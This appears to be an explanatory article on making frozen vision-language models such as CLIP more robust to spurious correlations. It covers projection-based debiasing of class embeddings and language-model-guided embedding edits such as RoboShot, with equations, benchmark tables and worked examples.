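# Making frozen foundation models more robust by editing their representations

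## Frozen models, distribution shift and what counts as an edit

A foundation model is a large model that its developers train once on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. When a task's data differ from the training data, accuracy can fall, sometimes badly. The usual remedy is to gather labelled examples and train the model further. Representation editing instead leaves the model frozen, meaning that no pre-trained weight changes, and alters the vectors that the model computes from an input, sometimes with a single subtraction. These vectors can be the embedding that an encoder outputs for an image or a text, or the activations inside the network that lead to that embedding.

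### How CLIP classifies without task training

Much of the research on such edits starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear map into the same vector space, so the vectors for a photograph and a sentence can be compared directly.

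Training runs on batches of N pairs, with N at 32,768. A batch allows N × N pairings of image and caption, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product once both have length 1.)

Nothing in that procedure involves a classification task. To get a classifier out of it, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a waterbird", runs the sentences through the text encoder and keeps the resulting vectors as class embeddings. A new image goes through the image encoder, and the prediction is the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Write û for the image embedding and ĉₖ for the embedding of class k, both scaled to length 1, and τ for a temperature that CLIP learned in training. The probability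 of class k is then

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\hat{u}^\top \hat{c}_k / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\hat{u}^\top \hat{c}_j / \tau)}$$

This is zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues point out that it amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. An edit can therefore change the image vector or the class vectors without changing either encoder.

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. It matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set. CLIP did poorly on satellite images, lymph-node tumours and counting objects. Editing the final embedding may not help with such tasks, because an edit can only rearrange information the encoder has already put into it.

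### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it takes more than one form.

A spurious correlation that holds in the training data can fail elsewhere. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes networks that detected pneumonia partly from hospital-specific metal tokens visible in chest X-rays. At a hospital with different tokens, that cue no longer helps, though pneumonia looks the same.

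A distribution shift can be a change in domain or style. For example, ImageNet Sketch keeps ImageNet's classes but replaces the photographs with sketches. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on this and four other "natural" shifts.

The sensor can degrade the image, for example when a badly set camera reduces the contrast. Researchers usually simulate this by changing contrast or brightness in software. Wortsman and colleagues classify such changes as synthetic and exclude them.

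Finally, the class frequencies can change while the images within each class stay the same. For example, a classifier built for a forest, where most birds are landbirds, might be used at an estuary, where most are waterbirds. The 2023 paper *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* comes closest to measuring this, although it varies the shares of groups (class plus background) rather than of classes alone. On the bird dataset Waterbirds, the same conventionally trained model averages 98.08% accuracy when the groups keep their training proportions and 88.09% when all groups count equally.

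Which edits might work depends on the kind of shift. Deleting the part of an embedding that encodes hospital tokens is a sensible response to the X-ray problem, but there is no obvious reason it would help with a dark photograph.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is one of two datasets that dominate the work on spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to control the correlation between bird type and background. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing dataset and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

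Class and background together define four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues attach the same four counts to the groups in a different order, but that order does not fit the 95/5 rule.)

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious attribute. Dark-haired women make up 44% of the data, dark-haired men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1% (1,387 of 162,770 training images). The correlation between hair color and gender was already in the photographs, not created by combining images.

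An invented example shows why researchers report more than an average on such data. Suppose a classifier meets 1,000 bird photographs in proportions not far from those of Waterbirds:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Waterbirds on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
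| All | 1,000 | 955 | 95.5% |

Average accuracy is 95.5%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, is 40%. If the classifier had missed all twenty waterbirds on land, average accuracy would still be 94.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues give a more formal reason to look at the worst group. They treat the training data as a mixture of groups and ask how a model would perform if the proportions changed in any way. Expected loss is linear in the proportions, so the worst mixture consists entirely of one group. A model's accuracy on any mixture of the known groups is therefore at least as high as its worst-group accuracy. This guarantee does not cover sketches or dark photographs, which no mixture of those groups would produce.

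The average depends on how the groups are weighted. With equal weights, the classifier in the table scores about 75%. In the real Waterbirds test set, half of each class appears on land and half on water, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. When Sagawa and colleagues report an average, they weight the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data.

Zero-shot CLIP is much less accurate on the worst group in Waterbirds than on average, even though it never trained on the Waterbirds training set. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, measured 92.2% average and 36.6% worst-group accuracy for the CLIP version with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, reported 77.3% and 39.6% for the same encoder. Different prompts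 or a different weighting of the groups could explain the large difference between the two averages, and comparing averages across the papers is risky without knowing which.

Waterbirds also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains by these errors why two methods unexpectedly scored better on a shifted version of the data than on the original. A difference of a point or two in worst-group accuracy on this dataset deserves little weight.

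### The fine-tuning family

Edits compete with several ways of training on task labels. Full fine-tuning runs gradient descent on every weight in the model. A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings. An adapter, in the form that Zhang and Ré test, is a small two-layer network that takes an embedding u and returns

$$f(u) = W_2^\top \sigma(W_1^\top u)$$

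where σ sets negative values to zero. The prediction then goes by similarity to the class embeddings, which stay as they were.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is a last-layer retraining method that replaces a normally trained network's final linear layer with one fitted on a small set in which every group is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it after an experiment that is also relevant to edits. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples, so that background predicted class perfectly. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on birds against plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. They also report in an appendix that the class scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a background score and a bird score.

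How far this generalises is open to dispute. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also looked at medical data and concluded that DFR can raise worst-group accuracy but "remains susceptible to spurious correlations".

WiSE-FT, the method of Wortsman and colleagues, fine-tunes the model and then averages the new weights θ₁ with the original ones θ₀:

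$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

They recommend α = 0.5 when no better value is known. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models.

A representation edit changes an embedding or an activation at inference. A frozen encoder does not by itself make a method an edit, since linear probes, adapters and DFR can all leave the encoder untouched. An adapter is an edit, though it needs task labels. A linear probe is not, because it replaces the classifier and leaves the embedding alone. Editing a class embedding is a borderline case. It changes the classifier's weights, but it counts as an edit because those weights are an output of the frozen text encoder, not parameters learned in pre-training. Full fine-tuning is not an edit, and neither is WiSE-FT when it averages whole networks.

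### Why people avoid fine-tuning

One reason to keep a model frozen is the cost of retraining it. Zhang and Ré note that the established methods for group robustness retrain at least one entire model and often more than one. Many users can't retrain the model at all, because they access it through a commercial interface that returns embeddings but not the weights.

Fine-tuning also requires task labels, and fine-tuning to improve performance on the worst-performing group requires group labels as well. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually every method for addressing spurious correlations uses group-labelled data, if only to choose hyperparameters.

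The third reason is that fine-tuning can damage the features a model learned in pre-training. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on ten datasets with a distribution shift. Fine-tuning was more accurate on test data like the training data, averaging 85% to the probe's 83%, but less accurate on the shifted data, averaging 59% to the probe's 66%.

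Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network. Even for this network, no known formula gives the path that fine-tuning takes, but they prove a lower bound on fine-tuning's error on shifted data. The prediction is vᵀBx, where B is the pre-trained feature extractor and v is a new head, and the rows of X are the training inputs. The main idea is that the gradient of the squared loss with respect to B is a product whose last factor is X. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so training never changes Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features for inputs that resemble the training data but leaves them unchanged in the remaining directions. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the features of a shifted input.

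The same paper also offers a remedy, which is to train a linear probe first and fine-tune from there. The head is then already good, so the features need to change less. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and by 10 points on shifted data. The damage from fine-tuning also depends on good pre-trained features and a large shift. With weaker features, or with test data very close to the training data, full fine-tuning could beat the probe on the shifted data too.

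Robustness can also fall when the features are not distorted. Wortsman and colleagues reprint results for CLIP in which only a linear classifier changed. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the five natural shifts fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Fitting a classifier closely to one dataset seems to be enough to reduce accuracy slightly on others, and any edit fitted to data could have the same effect.

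### What each kind of edit needs

Edits that leave the weights unchanged can still have other requirements. These vary greatly between edits, and the label "zero-shot" obscures the differences.

- Text only. Chuang and colleagues compute their edit from the embeddings of sentences that name the unwanted attribute, with no images and no labels. Somebody still has to know what the unwanted attribute is. RoboShot, the method of Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, gets its list from a language model.
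- Unlabelled test data. FIRE, a method from *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), inserts a small trainable editor after each transformer layer of the encoders and fits the editors to the test inputs by self-training. One of its objectives aligns statistics of the test data with those of the source data, so it probably needs some record of the source data too.
- A reference set. These are example inputs from which a method estimates how far to move an embedding. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) builds such a set without samples from the target domain. According to that paper, its rival TIE takes the size of its shifts from image embeddings of the target dataset's training split, which is a good deal more than a handful of examples.
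- Concept labels. Here someone has marked examples for the attribute to be removed, such as gender or background, though not necessarily for the task. Adila and colleagues name this as a limit on older methods for debiasing embeddings.
- Task labels. Adapters belong here, including the contrastive ones that Zhang and Ré propose, which train without group labels but do need the class of every training example.

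The second item covers several settings. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts label-free methods by the unlabelled data available: none, an abundant supply, a single batch or a stream. Adaptation is easier when a method can use the whole target dataset before making predictions than when it must make them as inputs arrive. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) uses the term "test-time adaptation" only for methods limited to a stream.

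Strictly speaking, only the text-only edits on the list work "without additional data". RoboShot needs only text in its basic form, but its "label-free" variant learns an extra projection from an unlabelled training set and uses a labelled validation set of as few as 100 examples. *Density-Aware Translation* argues that comparisons between itself, TIE and similar methods remain fair under the usual zero-shot protocol. That may be a reasonable convention among researchers, but it is less helpful to somebody who has a model, a list of class names and no images yet.

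### Concepts as directions

Many of these edits rest on one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in representation space, and the strength of the concept in an input corresponds to how far the input's vector extends along that direction. Adila and colleagues write it out for zero-shot classification. Let z₁, …, zₖ be concept directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. An image embedding is a weighted sum x = Σ αᵢzᵢ, and a class embedding is another, c = Σ βᵢzᵢ. Their dot product is then

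$$x^\top c = \sum_i \alpha_i \beta_i$$

with one term for each concept. The score for "waterbird" has a term for the bird, a term for the background and others besides. A waterbird in a bamboo forest gets the wrong label when the background term outweighs the bird term. If the assumption holds, one can delete the background term and leave the rest of the sum exactly as it was.

Some edits depend on the assumption more than others. Adding a vector to strengthen a concept requires only that the concept have a direction. Deleting a direction without side effects also requires that it be orthogonal to the directions the task depends on, which is a strong requirement in data where waterbirds mostly appear on water. An edit computed from text and used to classify images also requires that the difference between "a photo of a forest" and "a photo of a lake" point the same way in the shared space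 as the difference between images of forests and images of lakes.

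## Projecting unwanted attributes out of the class descriptions

Researchers were removing directions from embeddings well before CLIP existed. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did this to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it in text. Their main example was a set of 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. Differences between these vectors capture relations between words. For example, man − woman is close to king − queen, but it is also close to computer programmer − homemaker, and they wanted to remove associations like the latter.

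### Removing gender from word embeddings

The first step is to find a gender direction. The difference between a single pair of words, such as she − he, is a noisy estimate because many gendered words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is a verb applied to regulations. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested ten pairs as crude classifiers, counting a word as female if its vector lay closer to the female member of the pair. On 100 words that crowd workers had named as gendered by definition, she/he was right 92% of the time and Mary/John 75%. They therefore pooled the ten differences and took their first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction accounted for most of the variance.

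Call that direction g, with length 1. "Neutralizing" a word vector w means subtracting its component along g and rescaling the result to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w^\top g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w^\top g)\,g \rVert}$$

This applies only to words that should carry no gender, such as "nurse", while words like "queen" and "father" keep their gender. A further step, "equalizing", adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only along g, by the same amount on either side. A neutralized word such as "babysit" is then equally similar to both. Because equalizing also erases useful differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb, Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version, with a parameter that balances removing bias against staying close to the original vectors.

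### The same subtraction on class embeddings

Chuang and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP in 2023. One can subtract directions from class embeddings in the same way, without having to sort neutral words from gendered ones, because every class embedding should be neutral.

They first checked whether the class embeddings lean towards the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, the landbird embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with descriptions of land and 0.66 with descriptions of water. For the waterbird embedding, the figures are 0.65 and 0.70. On CelebA, dark hair is closer to "male" (0.83) than to "female" (0.78), and blond hair is closer to "female" (0.85) than to "male" (0.77). Some of the lean on Waterbirds may come from the words "land" and "water" in the class names, but CelebA has no such overlap.

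The edit begins with sentences that describe the attribute and leave out the class. For Waterbirds there are eight, among them "This is a land background", "This is a picture of a forest" and "This is a picture of an ocean". For CelebA there are six, such as "A photo of a man". The text encoder turns the m sentences into m vectors, which become the columns of a matrix A. The projection matrix is

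$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

and each class embedding z gives way to P₀z. With a single column a of length 1, this reduces to z − (aᵀz)a, the subtraction used for words. With several columns, the factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ allows for their overlap. "Forest" and "wood" point in nearly the same direction, and subtracting each in turn would remove the shared part twice. The result P₀z is at right angles to every column of A.

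The image embedding x stays as it was. That may look like half a job, but P₀ is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so

$$x^\top (P_0 z) = (P_0 x)^\top (P_0 z)$$

Projecting only the class descriptions therefore gives the same ranking of classes as projecting both the descriptions and the images. In the sum Σ αᵢβᵢ from the previous section, the background term is zero when the class's background coefficient β is zero, however much background the image contains.

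### Why the plain projection is noisy

The projection works only as well as A describes the attribute. Chuang and colleagues caution that a prompt's embedding only approximates the desired direction, and that a few prompts may not cover an attribute as varied as "background".

An invented two-dimensional example shows the effect of a small error in the estimated background direction. Suppose the first coordinate represents bird type, the second represents background, and a class embedding is (0.8, 0.6). The true background direction is (0, 1), and removing it would leave (0.8, 0). If the prompts instead yield (0.28, 0.96), which is about 16 degrees off, the projection gives (0.576, −0.168). This removes more than a quarter of the bird component and makes the background component negative, so the classifier now gives slightly higher scores to images with the opposite background.

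Another difficulty is that the columns of A are embeddings of whole sentences, so they contain everything that one caption shares with another. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by using differences between paired words, which cancelled out whatever the two words had in common. If a prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with a class embedding, removing the prompt's direction removes 0.83², or 69%, of the embedding's squared length, and surely only a small part of that is gender.

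### Calibrating with pairs of prompts

The remedy brings the differences back. Chuang and colleagues write pairs of sentences that name the same class and differ only in the attribute, such as "This is a picture of a landbird with land background" and the same sentence with "water background". If a projection removed the background perfectly, the two embeddings would coincide afterwards. So they look for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ and also brings the members of each pair together:

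$$\min_P \; \lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \lVert P z_i - P z_j \rVert^2$$

Here S is the set of pairs, λ sets how much the pairs count, and the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The loss is quadratic in P, so one can find the minimum by setting the derivative to zero. With D for the sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs, the condition is

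$$2(P - P_0) + \frac{2\lambda}{|S|}\, P D = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain P gives

$$P\left(I + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\, D\right) = P_0$$

The matrix in brackets always has an inverse, because it is the identity plus a sum that can't have negative eigenvalues. Multiplying by that inverse on the right yields the calibrated projection:

$$P^* = P_0\left(I + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\, D\right)^{-1}$$

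There is no training loop, only one matrix inversion.

Reading the product from right to left shows what happens to a class embedding. The inverse acts first. Let u be an eigenvector of D, let σ² be its eigenvalue, and write λ′ for λ/|S|. The inverse multiplies the embedding's component along u by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda'\sigma^2}$$

The component shrinks to one tenth of its size when λ′σ² = 9 and is unchanged when σ² is zero because the pairs do not differ in that direction. A direction in which many pairs differ has a large σ² and is almost entirely removed, while a difference specific to one sentence shrinks less. P₀ then removes whatever remains along the directions of the attribute prompts.

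The strength of the shrinkage depends on λ, which Chuang and colleagues set to 1,000. For CelebA they use just two pairs, one for dark hair and one for blond, so λ′ is 500. Suppose the sentence embeddings have length 1 and the members of each pair are very close, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Each difference then has a squared length of 0.02. If the two differences are parallel, σ² is 0.04, λ′σ² is 20, and less than 5% of the component remains. At this setting, calibration nearly deletes any direction in which the pairs noticeably differ. That fits their finding that λ matters little over the range they tried. Raising it from 200 to 1,000 improved worst-group accuracy by 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA.

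The same matrix can also be derived from an equalization loss. This loss favors a new vector that stays near a class embedding z but is equally similar to both members of every pair, so that "landbird" is no closer to "landbird with land background" than to "landbird with water background". The best compromise is z multiplied by the same inverse matrix, and applying P₀ to the result gives P*z. This method moves the class embedding and keeps the pair fixed, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues equalized by moving the pair. Because P₀ is applied last, it can make the similarities unequal again when the difference between two paired sentences lies only partly within the span of the attribute prompts.

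### Gains over zero-shot classification

Chuang and colleagues tested both versions on two CLIP models, one with the ResNet-50 image encoder and one with ViT-L/14, a larger encoder built as a transformer. These are their 2023 results for worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Encoder and dataset | Zero-shot | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
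| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6 (77.3) | 48.1 (83.6) | 74.0 (78.7) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9 (82.3) | 61.4 (86.4) | 82.2 (84.4) |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3 (84.4) | 61.4 (86.4) | 68.8 (84.5) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 (87.6) | 71.1 (87.0) | 76.1 (86.2) |

Plain projection has the same worst-group accuracy and the same average accuracy for ResNet-50 on CelebA as for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, which looks like an error. The match is still there in the May 2023 version of the paper. The Waterbirds figures are more likely to be wrong, because a separate experiment with ResNet-50 repeats the CelebA figures. But that experiment could have reused mistaken figures, so neither result is reliable enough to support an argument.

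The other entries show that plain projection is unreliable, since it helps on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 but slightly hurts on CelebA with ViT-L/14. The calibrated version beats zero-shot classification in all four rows, by 34.4 and 23.5 points on Waterbirds but only by 6.3 and 3.3 on CelebA, where zero-shot CLIP started with a higher score. Average accuracy hardly changes, though it drops by 1.4 points in one row.

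Chuang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately, using ResNet-50. On CelebA, calibration without P₀ reaches 81.6% worst-group accuracy, almost as high as the full method. On Waterbirds it reaches only 55.6%, and neither part alone comes close to the 74.0% they reach together. They attribute the difference to backgrounds being harder to describe in a prompt than gender.

The class names in the pairs are essential. When the pairs describe only the attribute ("a photo of a [spurious attribute]"), worst-group accuracy falls to 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA. The CelebA figure is 23 points lower than with no projection. So the difference between "male" and "female" on their own is a poor substitute for the difference between a blond man and a blond woman, at least in CLIP's text embeddings. Because the pairs need class names, each set of classes requires its own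 P*.

A matrix fitted on many classes can also work on classes it wasn't fitted on. Chuang and colleagues applied the calibration matrix, without P₀, to prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, fitting it on 80 professions and testing it on 20 others. The images became more varied in gender and race for the unseen professions as well. The edit sometimes failed, though. For example, the generator drew no women for "carpenter" with or without it.

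Their retrieval results are more mixed. The test runs ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person", on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age. Skew is the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the top 1,000 results and an equal share, so zero is ideal. With ViT-L/14, plain projection raised gender skew from 0.206 to 0.349, and calibrated projection gave 0.200, almost the same as without projection. Calibrated projection helped much more with race, cutting skew from 0.768 to 0.461.

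Computing P* requires no labels, but tuning the prompts and λ does. Chuang and colleagues report that they "found" two pairs sufficient for CelebA and that larger values of λ worked better, which they could only have learned by measuring accuracy on labelled images. Someone with a new task and no labels has to guess, and the result without class names shows how badly a reasonable-looking guess can perform.

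### Later tests on other attributes

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, compare their own method with both projections. For the original tasks their figures match those of 2023 to the decimal, suspicious pair included, so they are no independent check. But they also ran the projections on attributes that Chuang and colleagues had not tried. The task is still hair color on CelebA, with ResNet-50, and the figures are worst-group accuracy:

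| Spurious attribute | Zero-shot | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a hat | 61.9 | 73.6 | 78.1 |
| Chubby | 61.9 | 61.9 | 66.7 |
| Age | 77.9 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Calibration helps with hats and chubbiness but slightly hurts with age. (The zero-shot results for hats and chubbiness are identical, including the average, which may be another copying error.) Removing several attributes at once gives more erratic results. With gender and age together, calibrated projection lowers worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 69.1% across gender groups and from 77.9% to 69.6% across age groups. Adding wavy hair raises the age figure to 84.0%, well above zero-shot. It is hard to see why removing a third attribute would reverse the loss, unless the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. Yang and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, so they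 had less reason than its inventors to search for good prompts. Even so, the steady gains reported in 2023 seem partly due to testing on two well-studied tasks.

Text can also serve as training data. Yang and colleagues have a language model write 10,000 captions in which class and attribute are balanced, then train a few word vectors at the start of the class prompts to sort the captions correctly. This reaches 87.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, 19 points more than calibrated projection. The comparison isn't even, because their method takes a training run and they decide when to stop it by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, had earlier trained vectors to prepend to text queries. Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, train the projection itself on scenes that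 a language model describes.

A more basic objection concerns which attributes to remove at all. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, distinguish spurious correlations, such as between hair color and sex, from intrinsic dependence, where the class really is related to the attribute, as with high cheekbones and sex. They object that existing methods for CLIP, including the calibrated projection, address only spurious correlations. With intrinsic dependence, the class and attribute directions are unlikely to be orthogonal, as a clean deletion requires.

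*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* warns that text-side edits in general risk "cross-modal misalignment". CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, so a background direction computed from sentences may not match the one in photographs. Chuang and colleagues diagnose the bias using cosines between text embeddings only, which cannot show whether the two directions match. The gains on Waterbirds suggest that they match well enough there, but they may not for age, where the same method lost accuracy.

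## Editing embeddings along directions proposed by a language model

The projections in the previous section require a person who knows which attribute to remove and can write sentences about it. RoboShot gets the attributes from a language model instead. Adila and colleagues ask the language model what could mislead a classifier on the task, turn the answers into directions, and subtract them from each image embedding. They also ask which differences between the classes are genuine, and strengthen the embedding along the corresponding directions.

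### From questions to directions

For Waterbirds, the question to ChatGPT is "List the biased/spurious differences between [classes]", with the class names filled in. Suppose the answer contrasts "water background" with "land background". CLIP's text encoder g turns these two phrases, s₁ and s₂, into vectors, and the harmful direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

$$v = \frac{g(s_1) - g(s_2)}{\lVert g(s_1) - g(s_2) \rVert}$$

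The subtraction cancels whatever the two phrases have in common, as it does for paired words in the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues. When asked about the true visual differences, the language model gives pairs such as "short beak" and "long beak", and the same formula then produces a helpful direction u.

A language model can supply many pairs, and the resulting directions overlap. Adila and colleagues therefore replace the harmful directions with an orthogonal set that spans the same space, and do the same separately for the helpful ones. Each image embedding x then goes through one subtraction per harmful direction and one addition per helpful direction:

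$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{x^\top v}{v^\top v}\,v \qquad\qquad x \leftarrow x + \frac{x^\top u}{u^\top u}\,u$$

Each subtraction deletes the component of x along v, and the method then rescales x to length 1. The addition doubles the component along u. A factor other than two might work better, but finding it would take labelled images, so the method keeps two.

Making the directions orthogonal matters most when there are many classes, because the method then pairs up answers across classes and gets many near-copies of the same direction. Subtracting a direction again has no effect, since the first subtraction left no component to remove, but adding it again doubles the component each time, so ten copies would multiply it by 1,024. On PACS, a dataset with seven classes in four styles (art, cartoons, photos and sketches), CLIP ViT-B/32 has a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with orthogonal directions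 and 33.0% without them. On Waterbirds, which has only two classes, the same model does better without them (62.5% against 54.4%).

### A landbird over water

Adila and colleagues illustrate the method in a space with two axes, one for background and one for bird type. The first coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. An image of a landbird over water might have the embedding x = (0.7, 0.3). The class embeddings are (0.4, −0.6) for waterbird and (−0.4, 0.6) for landbird, so each has a component in the direction of that bird's usual background.

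The waterbird score is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10. The landbird score is −0.10, so the prediction is waterbird, which is wrong.

Suppose the language model's answers lead to the harmful direction v = (0.9, 0.1), which is mostly water but includes a little landbird. Then xᵀv = 0.66 and vᵀv = 0.82, and the subtraction gives

$$\hat{x} = (0.7,\; 0.3) - \frac{0.66}{0.82}\,(0.9,\; 0.1) = (-0.0244,\; 0.2195)$$

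The landbird score is now 0.1415 and the waterbird score −0.1415, so the prediction is correct. A helpful direction u = (0.1, 0.9) then moves the embedding to (−0.0006, 0.4337) and raises the landbird score to 0.260. These figures omit the rescaling to length 1, which doesn't change which class scores higher.

The example also shows how accurate v has to be. Before the edit, an image of a landbird over water is labeled correctly only if the ratio of its landbird component to its water component exceeds two thirds. After the subtraction, the ratio only has to exceed one ninth, and this remaining threshold is due entirely to the error in v. The image in the example has a ratio of three sevenths, so the subtraction would still correct the prediction if v were up to 23 degrees off. An image with a ratio below the threshold is still classified as a waterbird after the subtraction, and the addition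 then strengthens the wrong prediction.

So the edit can succeed without removing the background completely. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models With Foundation Models*, Adila and Sala describe the goal as improving robustness at little or no cost, not making embeddings fully invariant to the unwanted concept.

### What the theorems guarantee

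Two theorems extend this reasoning to more concepts and noisier directions. They assume k orthogonal concepts, of which S are harmful, R are helpful and the rest are benign. An image has coefficient αᵢ on concept i before the edit and Aᵢ afterwards. Each proposed direction targets one concept i and has a fixed coefficient γᵢ on it. Its coefficients on the other concepts are Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

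Theorem 4.1 limits what remains of a harmful concept s on average:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[A_s]\bigr| \le \frac{(k-1)\,\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2}\,|\alpha_s| + \sum_{t \ne s} \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_t^2}\,|\alpha_s|$$

The sum runs over all the other proposed directions, both harmful and helpful. If the directions are perfect, σ is zero and the harmful concept disappears. If every γ equals 1, the limit simplifies to (k + S + R − 2)σ²|αₛ|. With three concepts, one of each kind, and σ = 0.2, at most 12% of the harmful coefficient remains. With 500 concepts, ten of them harmful or helpful, the limit is below 100% of the original coefficient only if σ is under about 0.044. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the factor k − 1 "can look daunting", and for removal alone they also prove a version in which the first term cannot exceed |αₛ|.

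The guarantee is about the average over many random directions, but a user has only one set. In the worked example, the water coefficient after the subtraction is −0.0244. This is the sum of 0.0085 left over from the original water component and −0.0329 from the landbird component, because v contains a little landbird. The theorem's average excludes the second part because a random error in v would be −0.1 as often as 0.1, so the effects would cancel. They don't cancel for a single direction, and in this example the second part is larger than the first.

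Theorem 4.2 covers a helpful concept r. It adds the condition that the image's harmful coefficients are all zero or negative, and concludes that

$$\mathbb{E}[A_r] \ge \left(1 + \frac{\gamma_r^2}{\gamma_r^2 + (k-1)\,\sigma^2}\right)\alpha_r$$

With perfect directions, the helpful coefficient doubles. But the condition is strange, because the image in the worked example doesn't meet it, with a water coefficient of 0.7. If "land" is the opposite of "water", no image with either background meets it.

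The condition seems to result from a slip in the proof. A harmful direction usually contains a little of the helpful concept, so subtracting it removes some of that concept too. The loss is proportional to the image's helpful coefficient αᵣ, but the proof writes the harmful coefficient αₛ and then uses the sign condition to drop the term. With the right coefficient, the term is a loss whenever αᵣ is positive, whatever the signs of the harmful coefficients. Another theorem in the same appendix limits this loss, which gives a corrected result for positive αᵣ with no condition on the harmful coefficients:

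$$\mathbb{E}[A_r] \ge \left(1 + \frac{\gamma_r^2}{\gamma_r^2 + (k-1)\,\sigma^2} - \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2}\right)\alpha_r$$

For three concepts and σ = 0.2, the guaranteed factor falls from 1.93 to 1.89, so the conclusion survives when the noise is small.

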